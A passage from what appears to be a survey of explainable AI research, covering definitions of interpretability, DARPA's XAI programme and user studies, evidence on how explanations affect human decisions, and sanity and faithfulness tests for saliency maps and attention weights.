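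Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find the argument "too quick". They argue that understanding may be valuable in itself, and that even if it is only a means, it may be useful for many purposes, as money is. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, is closer to Krishnan and argues that opacity in medical models is a problem only if it threatens particular purposes, such as ensuring that a model works on new patients.

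Krishnan is right about goals that people can measure directly. Nobody had to read COMPAS's formula to find that it wrongly predicted arrest more often for black people than for white people. But the researchers on the pneumonia project would not have known to test for the asthma pattern without seeing it in a readable rule. Doshi-Velez and Kim had described this situation, in which people cannot list in advance everything they want to avoid. Krishnan did not claim that the case for abandoning the concept was decisive.

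### Theories of scientific explanation

Philosophers had theories of explanation long before XAI. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and facts. For example, we can explain why a steel ball rolls across a table using the law that magnets attract iron and the fact that someone has brought a magnet near the ball.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, applied this theory and three others to a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The network's weights and its rule of picking the most probable class serve as the laws, the pixel values are the facts, and the grade follows by arithmetic. A more complex network makes the deduction longer but no less valid, so Erasmus and colleagues conclude that all neural networks are already explainable. Complexity does reduce people's understanding,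 and "interpretation" means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. On this view, DARPA's chart should have shown accuracy trading off against understanding.

Beisbart and Räz object that this departs from how people use the words. Researchers who work on explainability evidently do not think they already have it. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2025, when it ruled that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation for people who are owed one. Erasmus and colleagues identify a real ambiguity, but a printout of the weights would not help a refused applicant.

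Beisbart and Räz prefer to define both explainability and interpretability in terms of understanding. This partly answers Rudin's argument that any simplified explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. They suggest requiring explanations to be true while allowing understanding to rest on simplified models, provided people know where the simplifications fail. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, goes further and argues that XAI has broadly been right to put interpretability ahead of completeness. An engineer who can test a surrogate model may be able to learn where its simplifications fail, but an applicant usually cannot.

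Mattioli and colleagues compare philosophers' move from Hempel's deductions to statistical accounts of explanation with AI researchers' move from rules like MYCIN's to statistical approximations of black boxes. The parallel is suggestive but loose. MYCIN's rules already carried degrees of certainty. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, and researchers approximate it because it is complicated, whereas some philosophers turned to statistics because events themselves might be a matter of chance.

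### Definitions in 2020 and since

In January 2020, Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer wrote in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that researchers still had no generally accepted definition of explainable AI. They called the existing definitions "wishful thinking" because they listed desirable properties without asking whether anyone could achieve them. They argued that even a perfect theory of cancer would be too mathematical for most doctors to understand.

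New terms added to the confusion. Schwalbe and Finzel report that later authors often cite Doshi-Velez and Kim as a basis for formal definitions, yet Schwalbe and Finzel's own glossary has separate entries for explicability, explainability, transparency, interpretability and comprehensibility. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia. Ten took "interpretability" to mean understanding the inside of a model, and participants generally saw "explainability" as broader, but the literature reviewed in the paper showed no such agreement. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) adds that most definitions concern the model and largely leave out the data used to train it.

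*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines its terms only provisionally. It uses "explainable AI" for methods that explain a black box through a second model or a measure of each feature's importance, and "interpretable AI" for models that developers and domain experts can understand directly. This is essentially Rudin's distinction, but Miller uses "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms.

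Miller's social account has come closer to general acceptance. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) reports some consensus that explaining is a social process, with information passing both ways until the recipient knows enough. *GFGE* (2026) also treats an explanation as both a process and a product, and notes that the recipient may understand it differently from the analyst who gave it. By this standard, a SHAP chart that an applicant cannot ask questions about is at most the start of an explanation.

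## DARPA's programme and experiments with people, 2016–2021

By 2016 researchers could produce many kinds of explanation but had little evidence that these helped anyone. That August DARPA invited proposals for a four-year programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence and asked bidders to say how they would measure the effect of their explanations. The programme's manager, David Gunning, told bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) to expect 8 to 12 technical teams, each costing roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA picked eleven, which started work in May 2017. At those rates they would have cost $35 million to $88 million over four years, not counting a twelfth team, made up of psychologists, or the Naval Research Laboratory, which was the evaluator.

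The programme was meant to help people who use AI systems, more than those who build them. One example was an intelligence analyst who uses software to search large collections of video and text and has to decide which results are false alarms. Another was an operator who decides which missions to give a drone.

According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA preferred the word "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted to make systems understandable through good explanations and was interested in the psychology of explanation. The credit-scoring researchers of 2007 had used "comprehensibility" for a property of the model. DARPA defined an explainable system as one that can give a user its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. A black box could meet this definition if it came with a good enough explanation.

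DARPA had three strategies in mind. The examples come from Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update that lists all eleven teams:

| Strategy | Idea | One team's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep explanation | Change a neural network so that it learns features people recognise, or train it to produce explanations | Raytheon BBN attached meanings to individual units of a network that answers questions about pictures |
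| Interpretable models | Learn a model with a more structured or causal form | The University of Texas at Dallas built models from probability and logic, which users could explore and correct |
| Model induction | Experiment on a finished model and infer a simpler one from its behaviour | Charles River Analytics added and removed concepts, such as objects in a scene, and built a causal model of the effects |

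DARPA gave LIME as an early example of model induction. The agency assumed that users would have to give up some accuracy for explainability, as shown in the chart that Rudin criticised, so it funded all three strategies to offer them a range of compromises.

The psychology team included William Clancey, who had discovered the gaps in MYCIN's rules when he tried to teach with them. The other members, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, were Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller. They began by surveying what psychologists and philosophers knew about explanation, and the survey became the review by Mueller and colleagues. DARPA also wanted them to write a computer model that would predict how well an explanation would work, but this proved too hard, and they produced descriptive models instead.

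### How DARPA defined success

Gunning and Aha admit that it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, but they say that the only proper test is whether an explanation helps its user. DARPA's framework had five measures:

- Satisfaction: how clear and useful the user says the explanation is.
- Mental model: whether the user understands the system, for instance well enough to predict what it will do next.
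- Task performance: whether the user makes better decisions.
- Trust: whether the user relies on the system when it deserves it and doubts it when it does not.
- Correctability, for "extra credit": whether the user can find and correct the system's errors.

An explanation that made analysts trust a bad system would fail the fourth test, even if they liked the explanation.

Each experiment was to compare four conditions:

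| Condition | What the user works with |
| --- | --- |
| With explanation | The explainable system, which explains every decision |
| Without explanation | The same system with its explanations switched off |
| Partial explanation | The same system with only some parts of its explanations |
| Control | A state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself |

The control is important because a system built to be explainable may be less accurate than an ordinary black box. Its users could then do better with the explanations than without them, but still worse than they would have with the black box.

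DARPA had planned for all the teams to work on common test problems in the second half of the programme. It dropped this plan in favour of a wider range of problems, so the teams' results are hard to compare.

### Results from 12,700 participants

Matt Turek, who had taken over from Gunning in 2019, summarised the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)* as the programme was ending in 2021. About 12,700 people had taken part in the teams' experiments. Some 10,800 worked through a study on their own, many as paid crowd workers online, and a researcher guided the other 1,900.

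Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that only gave decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for an explanation to help. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. But the effort of interpreting an explanation could make users do worse. Turek gives no effect sizes. He cites a May 2019 report on the first round of evaluations, so some of these findings may not draw on all 12,700 participants.

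Turek also describes a project in which Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested explanations for software that looks for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The explanations were similar X-rays, chosen to teach a radiologist how the software decides. The radiologists became better at predicting the software's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. This is a success on DARPA's mental-model measure, but it does not show that they would diagnose patients more accurately.

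Researchers at Berkeley used explanations to improve the model. Their method checks whether an image classifier bases its answer on the same kind of evidence as it did in training, and revises the answer if not. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are small, but they run counter to the trade-off DARPA had assumed between accuracy and explainability.

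*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, gives a fuller account of the Oregon State University team's experiments. The team built a simple game in which a program that had learned to play by trial and error controls a tank and repeatedly chooses which of four areas to attack. For each of 14 decisions, 124 participants predicted the program's choice and then saw what it did. One group got no explanation, a second got heat maps of what the program was attending to, a third got bar charts of the program's estimated rewards for each choice, and a fourth got both.

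At the end of the two-hour session, the participants wrote down how they thought the program worked, and the researchers graded the answers. Only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group with none. The bar charts helped people predict the program's choices more than the heat maps did. In every group, however, the accuracy of their predictions varied greatly from one decision to the next, and nobody seemed to improve with practice.

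The team then wondered whether people needed help using explanations. They adapted the after-action review, a US Army procedure from the 1970s for discussing an exercise afterwards. The army training game that gave XAI its name had offered its explanations in such a review. Participants watched a program play a more complex game. At set points they wrote down what they thought should happen next, watched what did happen, and then explained why. In a final experiment, everyone had the same explanations but only some people followed the procedure. Those who did found more of the flaws in the program's reasoning, and more of the flaws they reported were real.

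### Apartment prices and visible weights

Researchers outside the programme also ran experiments. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested the assumption behind readable models, that people make better use of a model they can read.

Across four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, some saw a model with two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) and others saw one with eight. Half of those shown each model saw its weights, and half saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so these four groups differed only in what they could see of the model. A fifth group had no model.

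After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments tested whether participants would follow the model when its prediction was bad. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom without considering the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

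People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so by this measure it was more interpretable. They also said they were slightly more confident in it than people with the hidden eight-feature model were in theirs. But they did not follow it more closely, even though copying the model would generally have reduced participants' errors on ordinary apartments. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not, although the weights showed exactly what was wrong with it.

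Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. In another experiment, people estimated every price before seeing any model, and those who could see the model's weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In a further one, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the harm from visible weights almost disappeared. The researchers concluded that the extra information had distracted people from the apartment itself.

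This is strong evidence against assuming that a readable model will help its users catch mistakes. It applies less to how Caruana's team used their pneumonia model. They checked its graphs for faults before anyone relied on it, and found the asthma pattern. The crowd workers had to price one apartment after another and had no reason to audit the model.

### SHAP and false alarms

Banks often use a classifier to raise alerts about problems such as possible fraud, and employees then decide which alerts are real. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP helps with this kind of work. Van Ipenburg worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank, but the participants were 159 people with basic knowledge of explainable machine learning.

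In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a random forest had correctly classified people in census records as earning more than $50,000 a year. Each student judged ten records twice, first with only the model's confidence score and then with SHAP values as well. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further test ruled out a true difference of five percentage points or more. In a separate round, the students reported almost the same mental effort with SHAP (4.81 on a nine-point scale) as without it (4.74). A second experiment with a different design also showed no significant improvement.

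The students' written reflections suggest that they took a SHAP explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct when it matched their intuition, and mentally adjusted the model's confidence score when it did not. One group noticed that a capital gain had lowered a person's predicted chance of a high income, found this odd, and concluded that the true chance was higher. This reasoning is sensible, but overall the SHAP values did not make the students noticeably more accurate. They relied mainly on the record itself and then on the confidence score.

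Weerts and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which SHAP did help people predict a model's output. The two results are compatible, because predicting a model's output is different from judging whether it is correct. The census records also had only five features, which a person can weigh up without help. Weerts and colleagues had expected SHAP to save time and effort only on records with many more features.

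### Explanations as persuasion

Several other experiments had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with them. The AI in these experiments was much better at the task than the participants were, as in these three examples:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI and its explanations |
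| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In all three, participants would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. An explanation could therefore raise their accuracy just by making them more willing to agree, whether or not it helped them tell good advice from bad.

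To separate these effects, Bansal and colleagues set up tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Some crowd workers judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 65% of the time. The experiments involved 1,626 people, with about 100 in each group. Workers on the review tasks earned an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

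Some participants worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases, chosen by either LIME or a researcher. For the logic questions, where no automatic method gave reasonable explanations, a researcher wrote a short argument for the AI's answer.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, they reached 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw LIME's highlights, they scored 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the answer and confidence score on any of the three tasks, and the explanations a researcher had prepared for the reviews did no better than LIME's.

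The averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its answer more often in both cases. Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by also highlighting the evidence for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

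Experts may be no less prone than crowd workers to trusting models too much. Bansal and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which explanations misled data scientists into overtrusting models they were considering deploying. Bansal and colleagues' own study is stronger evidence that misplaced trust does harm, because it measured what people decided, while Kaur and colleagues measured how much people said they trusted a model.

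### Agreement and conflict with DARPA's findings

The independent experiments support DARPA's view, expressed in Turek's warning, that mental effort can hinder users. In the apartment experiments especially, people shown eight weights did worst of all. The independent results are also compatible with DARPA's finding that explanations help only when a task is hard, which could account for the null result with five-feature census records. But difficulty is not sufficient, since people found the law school questions hard and still gained nothing from explanations beyond what the confidence score gave them.

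Other studies give weaker support to DARPA's finding that users prefer explanations. Most of Bansal's participants said the AI's help was useful, but fewer said its explanations were. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better. Results were mixed for trust and for tests of what people understood. Satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for DARPA's other measures.

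The sources disagree mainly about whether explanations help when the AI is wrong. Turek says that they are more helpful then. Bansal and colleagues found them harmful in those cases, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found much the same when people could see a model's weights.

Part of the answer may be that the participants had different tasks. In Oregon State's last experiment they were looking for flaws in the program, and in the husky experiment the students had to say whether they trusted a classifier. A strange explanation is a useful clue for someone judging a model. Bansal's participants wanted the right answer to a question, and to them an explanation was an argument for the AI's answer. The apartment experiments fit this account, since the harm almost disappeared once a note told people to be suspicious. However, none of these studies compared the two tasks directly with the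 same model and explanations, and Turek's summary does not identify the experiments behind its claim.

If this account is right, SHAP should be more useful to a bank's engineers checking a credit model than to a loan officer deciding on one application. An accurate confidence score might help the loan officer as much as SHAP.

### How often researchers tested explanations on people

Most new methods never went through an experiment of this kind. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers at twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpretable". They found 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining a model, and read how each had tested it:

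| Evidence for the method | Share of the 312 papers |
| --- | --- |
| Some quantitative test | 58% |
| A study with users | 22% |
| Only anecdotes, such as a few convincing examples | 33% |

The first two rows overlap because some papers measured their users' performance. Of the papers with a user study, 23% recruited experts in the relevant field, or about 16 of all 312 papers. Quantitative tests became slightly more common over the period, but the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20%.

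Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) later reported a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They identified a human study in only 128 of them (0.7%).

The difference comes mostly from how the two teams looked for user studies. Nauta and colleagues read the main text of every paper, so they could find a user study anywhere in it. Suh and colleagues had 18,254 papers, too many to read, so they searched titles and abstracts for a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". They then read the 253 papers that remained. The search terms did not include "user study", the usual name for such an experiment. The abstract by Bansal and colleagues describes "mixed-method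 user studies" but contains none of the required combinations, so the search would have missed their experiment with 1,626 people.

The two teams also counted different kinds of paper. Nauta's 312 papers all introduced a method and came from selective conferences where reviewers may expect some evidence. Suh's 18,254 included any paper, other than reviews, with a phrase such as "explainable AI" in its title or abstract. Many of these probably just applied an existing tool such as SHAP to a new problem, which would have given the researchers less reason to run a user study.

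The 0.7% figure is therefore a minimum, and Nauta's one in five is the better estimate for new methods. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search was imprecise, but point out that even if it missed nine in ten studies, the true share would be only 7%.

Of the 128 studies they read closely, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the system explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously bad one. These tests measure satisfaction or plausibility, and would not have revealed the misplaced agreement that Bansal and colleagues found. Some papers without a human study said they did not need one because their method was explainable by design, but users of the apartment model, which was also explainable by design, still overpriced the apartment with three bathrooms.

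## Tests of whether explanations reflect the model, 2018–2020

Experiments with people can show whether an explanation is useful or convincing, but not whether it is faithful to the model, because the participants do not know how the model reached its answer either. Researchers who made heat maps similarly had no correct map to compare theirs with, so they often judged a map by whether it looked right. From 2017, several groups used stricter tests, in which they changed the model or the input in a known way and checked whether the explanation changed as it should.

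Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, became important test cases. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient of the class score, as a plain saliency map does, but sets negative values to zero at each unit on the way back to the pixels, which gives a cleaner picture. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map shows roughly where the evidence for the class lies in the image, on a grid as coarse as 14 by 14. To add detail, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, multiplied this map by the guided backpropagation map and called the product guided Grad-CAM.

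Researchers had already noticed a fault in guided backpropagation. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, its map for the class "boxer" looked almost the same as its map for "tiger cat".

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a heat map cannot explain what a network has learned if an untrained network produces the same map. In their first test, they replaced the weights of a network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down in 17 steps until no trained weights remained. After each step they drew the heat map again and compared it with the original. They also randomised individual layers while leaving the others trained, and repeated the test on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or items of clothing.

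The second test shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7. A network can memorise such labels, and the one tested reproduced more than 95% of them, but it did no better than chance on new pictures. Its heat maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. The maps from the two guided methods hardly changed as the weights became random, and guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. The researchers also applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. Its maps for the trained network and for one with entirely random weights were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist could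 have found the map from the random network just as reassuring.

This fault is easy to miss by eye partly because guided backpropagation maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without a model or training. Edges tend to outline the object in a photograph, so a viewer who sees them highlighted may conclude that the network relied on the object. Adebayo and colleagues showed how edges can appear in the map for a very simple network, which applies one small filter across the image and adds up the positive results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the edges show up even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that Weili Nie and colleagues had already reached a similar result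 by theory. In Nie's analysis, guided backpropagation seems to partly reconstruct the input image, and under certain conditions random weights do not change its map.

The researchers compared the maps using rank correlation, which orders the pixels by score and is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They calculated it with and without the signs of the scores, and used two other measures to compare the maps' visual structure. For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. Without signs, the maps stayed similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in one photograph after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. With signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layer. Integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image remains visible in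 the map even when the gradient is random.

### Changing the input

Other researchers changed the input rather than the trained network. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two networks that classified handwritten digits. Black was coded as 0 and white as 1 in the first network's images, and black as −1 and white as 0 in the second's. To cancel this shift, the researchers changed the constant in each of the second network's first-layer units from *b* to *b* − *w*·*m*, where *w* is the unit's weights and *m* is the shift. The two networks then had the same weights and gave the same output for every digit, so their heat maps should have matched.

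Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. LRP and multiplying the gradient by the input both failed because they depend on the pixel values. Integrated gradients passed with a black image as its baseline but failed with a baseline of zero, which is black for the first network and white for the second. Kindermans and colleagues then designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the heat map of a digit, and integrated gradients failed with the black baseline too.

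The cat appears only if somebody tampers with the data, and suitable preprocessing would remove it. The simpler failure is more worrying in practice, because an engineer could choose either scale for the pixels without expecting the choice to affect the explanation. Guided backpropagation passed this test but failed the randomisation tests, so a method can pass one test and still have a fault that another would find.

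Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to a photograph that were too small to see and altered its heat map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. At each step, their method changed the pixel values in the direction that most reduced the scores of the map's brightest parts, or most increased the scores in a region the researchers had picked. In one photograph of a truck, this moved the bright area to a cloud above the truck.

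Even randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 8 levels of brightness left, on average over 512 photographs, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. Deliberate attacks also changed explanations that name the most influential training pictures. After an attack on photographs of flowers, only two of the top five training pictures remained on average.

Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy, and who would get a different answer from an image that looks identical. They do not say that the heat maps were wrong. A gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at each image, but that sensitivity changes abruptly between the two. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so nobody could change its gradient map by altering the image. For a deep network, a map can be faithful to the network and still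 be a poor guide to where to take a biopsy.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Adebayo's group had published a first version of its results as a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). In a note about that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, blamed the measure of similarity for the results. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, these pixels get an attribution of zero from any network, and the ties push the unsigned correlation towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, the same as they got when they multiplied a digit by two sets of random numbers and compared the results. When they kept the signs and counted all the pixels, the correlation fell to zero.

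Integrated gradients depends on the weights. The later paper by Adebayo's group reported both versions of the measure. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at pictures rather than correlations, and that a carelessly made picture can hide the difference.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed failed sanity checks to the task. When an image contains only a digit, a random network's map may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, and the correct map would highlight it too. They made tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the object from a certain group, here the espresso. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted both halves for an untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one.

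This refutes the strong claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. But someone with an ordinary photograph still cannot tell whether the map comes from the model's training or from the edges in the image. Yona and Greenfeld knew the correct map only because they had designed the task, and their evidence is mainly example maps that readers must judge by eye. They conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to choose between methods.

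Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. They blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better on this test than plain gradients or integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test. (Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP.) They offer two reasons:

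- **Noise scores well.** One of the measures of visual structure depends on how the two maps vary together within each patch. Two maps of unrelated random dots do not vary together at all, so a method that drew random dots would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.
- **The lower layers survive.** If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing built on top of them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after the upper layers become random. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times any in the second. By a theorem in the paper, the chance that the second group makes the larger positive contribution is at most about 3%.

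Some networks also have connections that skip a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should have changed little. They suggest that randomising from the bottom up might be a better test, and that researchers should treat the existing test only as pass or fail.

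The argument about lower layers works well for partly randomised networks but explains less about the X-ray example, where every layer was random and the map still looked the same. Binder and colleagues admit that the blurring test has a weakness too. A network may react to a blurred patch because the image looks strange, not because the image has lost evidence. Sara Hooker and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem in 2019 by removing the highest-scoring pixels and retraining the network. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), several methods did about as badly on their test as a random ranking of the pixels.

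### Is attention an explanation?

Many language models of the time used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates a summary after each word. An attention layer then gave each position in the text a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the model based its answer on the weighted average of the summaries. These weights seemed to provide an explanation without extra work, and researchers often displayed them as a heat map over the text and took the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the answer.

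Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for treating attention weights as explanations. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither condition held reliably. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on messages about baseball and hockey.

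For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for attention weights as different as possible from the originals that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In a review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the model put much of its attention on "waste". They moved the attention to other words, mainly "was", and the score stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the score.

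Attention agreed with gradients much better (0.65 on film reviews) in a simpler model that processed each word separately. This may be partly because a recurrent network's summary at "was" also contains information about the words around it, so a weight on that position is not a weight on that word alone.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) also altered the attention weights of trained models. They reached a milder conclusion, that attention "noisily predicts" how important inputs are to a model but is not a fail-safe indicator.

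Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had substituted new attention weights separately for each review, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

They first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions in which every position had the same weight. On two sets of news texts this made almost no difference, so those texts could not settle the question. They also retrained the original model from different random starting points and found that, for some patients' records, the attention weights varied a good deal from this change alone.

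Next they trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This worked, though the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they passed each set of weights to a simple model that looked at every word in isolation, to see whether the weights pointed to useful words. The table gives its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

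| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Film sentences | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The imitator's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three of the four datasets, which is evidence that attention finds words that are informative for the task. It does not establish that the original model relied on those words, and the imitator made nearly the same predictions with quite different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that the imitators should concern anyone who wants a faithful one.

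The dispute went on for years. *Order in the Court* (2021) notes that other researchers had asked why the faithfulness of attention mattered when saliency methods already existed. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work arguing that the answer depends heavily on the task.

### Faithfulness separated from plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, attributed much of the confusion to papers that did not say whether they were testing how convincing an explanation was or how faithful it was to the model. Confusing the two could be serious, because a judge who sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score may be worse off than one who sees none.

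Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. They argued that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they knew how the model worked they would not need an explanation. Comparing the explanation with words that people have marked as important does not solve the problem, since the model may have used other words. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the more sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. This system would pass DARPA's main test, which was whether explanations help their users.

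They apply the same standard to readable models and, using attention as their example, say that "inherent interpretability" is a claim that needs proof. This objection matters little for a short rule list, because the rules are the whole computation. It matters more for the image networks Rudin proposed, which are only partly readable.

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests, which they did not necessarily endorse. Earlier cases in the field's history show how each can fail:

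| Assumption | A test that relies on it | A case where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way | Training an imitator with different attention | A surrogate can match a model's predictions and compute them differently |
| A model reasons similarly about similar inputs if its outputs are similar | Making tiny changes to a photograph | A network's gradient can differ sharply between two nearly identical images |
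| Parts of the input contribute independently | Deleting the highest-scoring words | In "1 OR 1", deleting either input changes nothing |

Like Rudin, Jacovi and Goldberg expected any simplified explanation to be wrong for some inputs. But they thought continually producing such counterexamples was unproductive, and called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They proposed instead to measure how faithful explanations are for particular tasks or kinds of input. A bank might learn, for example, that an explanation method is reliable for most applicants but not for those with unusual incomes.

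### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The randomisation test has become routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, uses it to check the heat maps of a new image model. Sarpong and Commey consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task.

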